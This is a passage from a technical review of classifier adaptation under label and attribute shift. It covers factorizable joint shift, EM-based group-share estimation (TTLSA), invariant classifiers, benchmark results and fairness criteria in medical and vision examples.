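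It also leaves the disease rate undetermined. In 2022, Tasche proved that with two classes, a factorizable joint shift can match the target features exactly for any prior between zero and one. In the age example, we can construct such a shift by multiplying the odds of illness in all the source posteriors by any fixed multiplier and keeping the target features as observed. Multipliers of 0.2 and 5 both fit the unlabelled data perfectly, but the first implies that 12 percent of the target population is ill and the second implies 56 percent.

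Knowing the prior from another source, such as official statistics, would determine the multiplier but would not correct the classifier. With the true prior of 0.3, the posterior for young people with the symptom would be 0.59 instead of 0.40.

He et al. also proposed a method for estimating the two parts of the weight, called joint importance aligning. They reported that without target labels it tended to return plain covariate shift. Tasche traces this to a step in the method's objective that implicitly assumes an unchanged posterior. He et al. divided the features into discrete cells to prevent this, but that does not remove the underlying ambiguity.

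### An EM algorithm for factorizable joint shift

In *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited*, Tasche extends the theory to labels of any kind, including numbers such as the size of an insurance claim. To limit the ambiguity, he requires the label part b(y) to equal the actual change in the label's frequency, q(y)/p(y). His EM algorithm starts with b(y) = 1 and repeats two steps:

- implied h(x,z) = average of b(y) among source cases with features x and z
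- new b(y) = b(y) × average of [observed h(x,z) / implied h(x,z)] among source cases with label y

Here the observed h(x,z) is q(x,z)/p(x,z), the factor by which these features have become more or less common. If the label is a class, the procedure is the same as MLLS. Under mild conditions, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the observed and implied feature distributions never increases from one round to the next, but it may not reach zero.

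A covariate shift can then account for any remaining mismatch. In the age example, the algorithm estimates a prior of 0.314, as MLLS does. This label shift implies about 277 old people and 102 young people with the symptom, while the target population has 300 and 75. Reweighting the features makes the fit exact but leaves every posterior unchanged, so young people with the symptom still have a posterior of 0.62 instead of 0.40.

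Tasche also considers methods that transform the features until label shift holds. If the transformation keeps all the information about the label, the original features follow a factorizable joint shift. He therefore suggests that a developer could skip the transformation and run the EM algorithm on the original features. Under CPS, the algorithm would still apply the same correction at every age.

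The ambiguity returns when labels are numerical. In one of Tasche's examples, the label follows a bell curve in the source population and the only feature has two values. The first value occurs in about 16 percent of source cases and 40 percent of target cases. Tasche ran the algorithm from three different starting points. Each run matched the 40 percent almost perfectly within 25 to 52 rounds, but the three estimated label distributions clearly differed, because a single observed frequency cannot determine a whole distribution. He suggests the source distribution as a natural starting point and leaves sparse joint shift with numerical labels to future research.

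## When the attribute is not recorded in the target data

CPSM corrects each patient's posterior according to their age group, so it requires every patient's age. But a chest X-ray may come without the patient's sex, and a photograph of a bird is not labeled with whether the background is land or water. If the training data include such attributes but the target data contain only images or text, a developer can either adapt by inferring the attribute from x and estimating its new link with the label, or ignore the attribute by training a classifier whose performance does not depend on that link.

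### Estimating the group shares

Sun and colleagues adapt with a method they call Test-Time Label-Shift Adaptation (TTLSA). They train one model on the source data to predict label and attribute together. In the age example, it would output four probabilities p(y,z|x), one for each group. Counting source cases gives the group shares p(y,z). EM then takes these shares as its first guess for q(y,z) and repeats two steps:

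- expectation: q(y,z|x) ∝ p(y,z|x) × q(y,z) / p(y,z), for each target case
- maximisation: new q(y,z) = average of q(y,z|x) over all target cases

This is MLLS with groups in place of classes. The method finally sums the probabilities over the attribute, as in the earlier formula for a classifier that takes only x as input.

Suppose each image in the age example reveals whether a person has the symptom and whether their bones show a sign of ageing. The sign appears in 95 percent of old people and 5 percent of young people, whether ill or healthy. In the target population, 28.9 percent of images show both, 8.6 percent only the symptom, 21.1 percent only the sign and 41.4 percent neither. Only the true group shares fit these four frequencies, so EM finds them with enough data. The posterior probability of illness for people with the symptom but without the sign then falls from 0.61 to 0.46,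 which changes the decision from ill to healthy. The error rate falls from 0.165 to 0.158, compared with 0.15 for a corrected classifier that is given everyone's age.

### What the features have to reveal

EM maximises the log-likelihood of the target features, which, up to a constant, is

sum over target cases of log [sum over y and z of q(y,z) × p(y,z|x) / p(y,z)]

The expression in brackets is linear in the group shares, so its logarithm is concave. The shares must be non-negative and add up to one, so their possible values form a convex set. EM therefore cannot get stuck at a local maximum below the global one, whereas it can with CPSM's regression.

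Without a regression, however, TTLSA has to cut a numerical attribute such as age into bands, and the number of shares to estimate grows quickly with the number of attributes. In such situations, Sun and colleagues add a Dirichlet prior, which works like adding a few imaginary cases to every group and stabilises the estimates of small shares.

A concave likelihood can reach its maximum at more than one point. A unique maximum requires that no group's feature distribution be a weighted combination of the others. This is stricter than the condition Sun and colleagues give, which is that x contain some information that distinguishes the groups. In the age example, the symptom alone meets their condition because it occurs at a different rate in each of the four groups, but a single symptom rate cannot determine three unknown shares. EM would therefore stop at a point that depends on its first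 guess. CPSM needs x to distinguish ill from healthy people of a known age, whereas TTLSA also needs x to contain information about age.

### Training the joint model

Sun and colleagues calibrate the joint model on held-out source data with bias-corrected temperature scaling. When they left this step out in a test on chest X-rays, performance fell and varied more between runs. The gap between TTLSA and a version given the true group shares also became large. They conclude that calibration helps mainly by improving EM's estimate of the shares.

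Calibration cannot supply features that the network never learned. If nearly all ill people in the source data are old, a network may learn to recognise age and little else. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues use logit adjustment, which adds log p(y,z) to the network's score for each group during training and fits the sum to the source labels. Because the added term accounts for how common each group is, the network's own scores have to fit a population in which all groups are equally large. After training, adding the term to these scores gives the source posteriors used in EM.

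### Classifiers that ignore the attribute

Without the added term, the network's scores already form a classifier of the other kind, designed to make predictions that are independent of the attribute given the label. As shown in an earlier section, such a classifier's error rate in each class stays the same under any CPS.

The simplest way to weaken the link is to discard training cases until all groups are equally large. In the age example, the smallest group has 100 people, so a developer would keep 400 of 1,000. In the bird dataset of Sagawa and colleagues, 224 of 4,795 pictures would remain.

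Weighting can remove the link between label and attribute while keeping every case. Makar and D'Amour weight each case by p(y) × p(z) / p(y,z), where y is the label and z is the attribute. This leaves the share of each class and each attribute value unchanged. In the age example, the weights are 0.75 for old people who are ill, 1.17 for old people who are healthy, 1.5 for young people who are ill, and 0.875 for young people who are healthy. In the weighted data, 30 percent of each age group is ill.

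Makar and D'Amour also penalise the network when its internal representations differ between men and women. They compared the sexes either within each class or across all patients after weighting. The weighted comparison was more stable in their X-ray experiments, because splitting a training batch by class leaves few cases to compare. In a batch of 64 images, about 19 show pneumonia, and only about two of those come from men.

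Comparing the sexes across all patients without weights would make the predictions independent of sex, even if the disease is more common in one sex. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, cite a proof that the error rates of two groups must then add up to at least the difference in their disease rates. In the target population of the age example, the sum would be at least 40 percentage points, even if the symptoms identified the disease perfectly.

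The same problem affects methods that make source and target features look alike. Tachet des Combes, Zhao and colleagues (2020) prove in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* that such methods must make errors when the class shares differ between source and target. They instead match the features within each class, using estimated class weights because the target labels are missing. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) points out that a classifier built on features matched this way satisfies equalized odds, a fairness criterion described below, with source and target as the demographic groups.

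Worst-group training, the method of Sagawa and colleagues, gives more weight to whichever group currently has the highest loss. This lowers the error of the worst group, and with it the upper bound on the target error, without requiring the groups to have equal error rates.

### When balancing does not give flat performance

Sun and colleagues explain that balanced training leads to an invariant classifier when the link is "purely spurious", meaning that the label affects x only through a part of x that the attribute does not affect. This is plausible for pneumonia and sex. The age example does not meet this condition because the symptom depends on age. A classifier trained on balanced groups would still classify everyone with the symptom as ill, and its error rate would still change from 0.19 to 0.165.

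Bounos, Groisman and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant Feature Extraction Through Conditional Independence and the Optimal Transport Barycenter Problem*, directly enforce independence between the features and the attribute given the label. They remove the part of the attribute that the label predicts, then look for features unrelated to the remainder. When all variables are jointly normal, this is equivalent to independence given the label, and the best features have an explicit formula.

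They illustrate the idea with a numerical label y and attribute z, each with variance one, whose correlation changes between populations. The two features are

x₁ = z + noise

x₂ = y − z + noise

The attribute cancels in the sum x₁ + x₂, leaving only the label and noise. To compare the two responses, let each noise term have variance 0.5 and the source correlation be 0.9. The table shows the mean squared error of the best linear predictor of each kind. Always guessing the average would give an error of 1.

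| Target correlation | Uncorrected | Trained on uncorrelated data | Invariant | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| −0.9 | 1.49 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

The invariant predictor has the same error everywhere. The adapted predictor is never worse, because it can use the same sum and also the new correlation, which can be estimated from the variance of x₂ in unlabelled data. Training on uncorrelated data, the equivalent of balancing, does not give a constant error here. Even when label and attribute are unrelated, x₁ helps to cancel some of the noise in the sum, so the predictor weights the two features unequally and the attribute no longer cancels.

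### Tests across 21 target distributions

Sun and colleagues compared the two responses on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits printed in red or green. The label is whether a digit is below five, and the attribute is its colour. They created 21 target distributions by mixing two populations in steps of 5 percentage points. Colour and label were perfectly linked in each population, but in opposite directions. They trained on a 95-to-5 mixture of the two, so colour predicted the label strongly but not perfectly.

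They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The uncorrected model's AUC fell steadily as the link between label and attribute weakened and reversed, but AUC stayed roughly flat for the invariant models, which were trained with subsampling or logit adjustment.

The adapted model's performance followed a U-shaped curve. At the bottom, where colour and label were unrelated, it matched the invariant models because colour gave no information about the label. It outperformed them by more as the link grew stronger in either direction. TTLSA estimated the group shares from batches of 64 or 512 unlabelled images, and with the larger batches it performed more like a version that received the true shares.

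The results were similar on CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. The label was pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and the attribute was the patient's sex. Sun and colleagues trained a logistic regression on features from an existing X-ray network. A classifier could predict sex from these features with an AUC of 0.97 but effusion with an AUC of 0.86, so sex was an easy shortcut. TTLSA again outperformed the invariant models, which outperformed the uncorrected one. A network trained on the raw images gave the same ranking but lower performance.

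The researchers created the shifts by sampling, as in the hospital tests of CPSM. The U therefore shows how much adaptation can gain when CPS holds, but not how often CPS holds between real hospitals.

### Four standard benchmarks

Sun and colleagues also used four benchmarks with fixed target data. Waterbirds is the bird task of Sagawa and colleagues, with background as the attribute, and CelebA is their blond-hair task, with sex as the attribute. The MultiNLI task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the attribute is the presence of negation words. The CivilComments task is to detect toxic comments, and the attribute is whether a comment concerns a minority group. The table gives the average accuracy in percent.

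| Dataset | Share of largest group, source → target | Uncorrected | Worst-group training | Subsampling | TTLSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 73 → 39 | 93.2 | 93.1 | 93.5 | 95.2 |
| CelebA | 44 → 49 | 95.9 | 94.7 | 93.4 | 95.6 |
| MultiNLI | 49 → 49 | 82.7 | 81.2 | 72.2 | 82.6 |
| CivilComments | 55 → 65 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 79.6 | 85.0 |

On Waterbirds, rare combinations such as waterbirds on land become much more common in the target data, and TTLSA gains two percentage points by adapting to them. CelebA and MultiNLI hardly shift, so TTLSA has little to correct.

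On CivilComments, TTLSA is three points less accurate than the uncorrected model. Sun and colleagues explain that the largest group becomes even larger in the target data, which favours a model that has specialised in it. TTLSA starts from a network trained as if all groups were equally large, and adjusting the group shares afterwards does not fully make up for that. The accuracies for individual groups fit this explanation: the uncorrected model was about 96 percent accurate in one class and 52 to 55 percent in the other, while TTLSA scored 87 to 92 percent and 70 to 71 percent.

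Sun and colleagues' main table also reports worst-group accuracy, but those figures come from the balanced network before adaptation. On CelebA, the table lists a worst-group accuracy of 84.7 percent beside an average of 95.6 percent, although no single model achieved both. When they tuned TTLSA for average accuracy, its worst-group accuracy was only 47 percent, better than the uncorrected model's 40 percent but well below the 69 percent from worst-group training. On MultiNLI, TTLSA's worst-group accuracy was 57 percent, 11 points below the uncorrected model's. A developer therefore still has to choose between average and worst-group accuracy.

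### When few training cases have the attribute

TTLSA needs the attribute in the training data, where it may also be scarce. To address this, Sun and colleagues used the cases that had the attribute to train a model to predict it, filled in probabilities for the rest, and then trained the joint model on all the cases. With the attribute missing from about 94 percent of training cases, average accuracy on Waterbirds was 95.1 percent, almost the same as before.

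The claim that accuracy "barely drops" is too favourable for CivilComments, where average accuracy fell from 85.0 to 80.4 percent and worst-group accuracy from 79.3 to 66.6 percent. The tuning data also still had every attribute.

If nobody has recorded the attribute, unlabelled images cannot show which features to distrust. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) explains why, using the bird pictures. A bird's shape and its background are equally useful for describing the picture, and nothing in the picture indicates which of them will keep its link with the label, so that information has to come from elsewhere.

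Contextual variables are one possible substitute for a missing attribute. Bounos and colleagues use variables that are related to the attribute but do not affect x directly. In their setting, these work exactly as well as the attribute if they capture all of its variation that matters. For example, a patient's occupation might stand in for unrecorded dust exposure.

Another source is variation between several labelled datasets. Ng and colleagues learn hidden factors from such datasets and separate those that influence the label from those it influences. In a picture of a horse, the head helps define the label, while a saddle is there because of the horse. The researchers show that finding all the factors relevant to the label is not always enough for adaptation, because the right correction depends on each factor's role.

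### A nuisance to remove or information to use

The argument for ignoring the attribute is that an invariant classifier needs no target data, so it can handle the first patient at a new hospital. TTLSA needs a batch of target cases first, and its estimates go out of date if the population changes again. The CivilComments result suggests that TTLSA's training also reduces accuracy somewhat on common groups. If a new scanner changes the images, EM's estimates of the group shares can change even when the shares themselves have not.

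But an invariant classifier doesn't use a patient's group to help interpret an ambiguous image, which is why Sun and colleagues adapt the classifier instead. The U-shaped curves show how much is lost by ignoring the group.

Petersen and colleagues add a medical objection to invariant representations. Suppose disease is mostly severe in one group and mostly mild in another. To give both groups the same distribution of internal representations, a network has to represent mild cases in one group like severe cases in the other. Giving the groups equal distributions of risk scores within each class is also incompatible with calibration in each group, except in special cases. A developer who wants equal error rates can adjust the decisions without forcing the representations to match.

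Petersen and colleagues also warn that a representation can be invariant on one dataset but not on another. This is less of a problem under CPS because, as Bounos and colleagues show, if independence given the label holds in the source, it also holds in the target. The warning applies when the images within a group change.

In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) prove that removing group information has fundamental limits when test data come from the same distribution as training data. They conclude that its value depends on the type of bias in the data. There is therefore a stronger case for adaptation when CPS is plausible, enough unlabelled target data are available and average performance matters most. An invariant classifier is safer when the target population is unknown or changes too quickly to measure.

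Some recent methods adapt without taking a position in this dispute. *Multi-Label Test-Time Adaptation with Bayesian Conditional Priors* (2026) works with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text description. When the method is confident that a picture contains a fork, for instance, it raises the score for a knife by

log P(knife given fork) − log P(knife)

The method estimates both probabilities by keeping a running count of its own predictions on target images. The fork is the attribute here. The method assumes that the visual evidence for a knife is the same with or without a fork, which is a stricter assumption than the one in CPS. Any errors in its predictions also carry over into the counts.

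### Fairness when the link changes

When the attribute is sex, race or age, a developer may also have to meet a fairness criterion. Asiaee and Aryan examine what happens to three such criteria under CPS. In the fairness literature, a "group" is everyone with the same attribute value, such as all old people. Equalized odds requires the same detection rate and the same false-alarm rate in every group. Demographic parity requires the classifier to flag the same share of each group, and predictive parity requires a flag to be equally reliable in each.

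The table applies the criteria to the uncorrected classifier in the age example, with all figures in percent.

| | Old, source | Young, source | Old, target | Young, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill people it flags | 90 | 60 | 90 | 60 |
| Healthy people it flags | 30 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| All people it flags | 54 | 20 | 60 | 15 |
| Flagged people who are ill | 67 | 60 | 75 | 40 |

The first two rows cannot change under CPS, so a classifier that satisfies equalized odds in the source population also satisfies it in the target population. The gap in the share flagged grows from 34 to 45 percentage points, and the gap in the reliability of a flag grows from 7 to 35. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a useful classifier can satisfy demographic parity both before and after a shift only if the changes in disease rates happen to have the same effect on the share flagged in each group.

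To restore demographic parity, the method corrects each group's posteriors and then sets a separate threshold for each group. On census data with simulated shifts, this reduced the gap between groups in the share flagged from 18.9 to 1.3 percentage points and lowered accuracy from 84.6 to 82.1 percent. On artificial data, most of the benefit came from the thresholds. Adjusting them without correcting the posteriors reduced the gap from 10.6 to 2.3 points. The full method reduced it to 2.0 points but increased the violation of equalized odds from about 3 to 15 points.

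This method needs everyone's attribute at deployment. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) tests whether an inferred attribute can take its place for classifiers that return a set of plausible labels. The target was for the set to contain the true label in 90 percent of cases. With a single threshold for all images, an ordinary model on Waterbirds reached 89 percent overall but only 51 percent for waterbirds on land. Using a separate threshold for each combination of label and background raised the model's worst-group coverage to 85 percent without retraining.

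With a shared threshold, worst-group coverage differed by up to 36 percentage points between training methods, but with separate thresholds it differed by at most 2.4. Coverage also stayed nearly constant when Octadion and colleagues weakened the link between label and attribute, because the thresholds do not depend on how common each group is. When they predicted the attribute from the image instead of using the recorded one, worst-group coverage changed by no more than 2 points in 30 of 34 comparisons. Separate thresholds did produce larger sets. For the Waterbirds model above, the average set size for the worst group rose from 1.08 to 1.28 labels.

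Real changes between domains will be harder to handle than these simulated ones. *Face4FairShifts* (2025) offers a test with face images from four visual domains, and the links between sensitive attributes and labels differ strongly between them. The style of the images also differs, so the CPS assumption may not hold.

High accuracy does not settle whether a classifier should use sex or race. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that rules on equal treatment may discourage or forbid this use. They reply that people often support such rules because they want a model to work well in populations with a different make-up, and that adaptation can serve that purpose. This addresses concerns about performance, but not the objection that a patient's sex or race should play no part in the decision. Sun and colleagues accept that there can be valid reasons to avoid such information altogether, and they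 ask developers to check that any use of it benefits people.

Octadion and colleagues set a stricter limit on inferring an attribute that a person has not disclosed, because the inference assigns a sensitive label to that person and is sometimes wrong. They recommend such inference only where the operator already holds the attribute lawfully, or for an internal audit that never affects a decision about an individual. TTLSA computes a probability for the patient's sex from every X-ray and uses that probability in the diagnosis, although it does not report the patient's sex. By the standard of Octadion and colleagues, a hospital could use TTLSA only if it already held the patient's sex lawfully, and in that case it could apply a correction for a recorded attribute instead.
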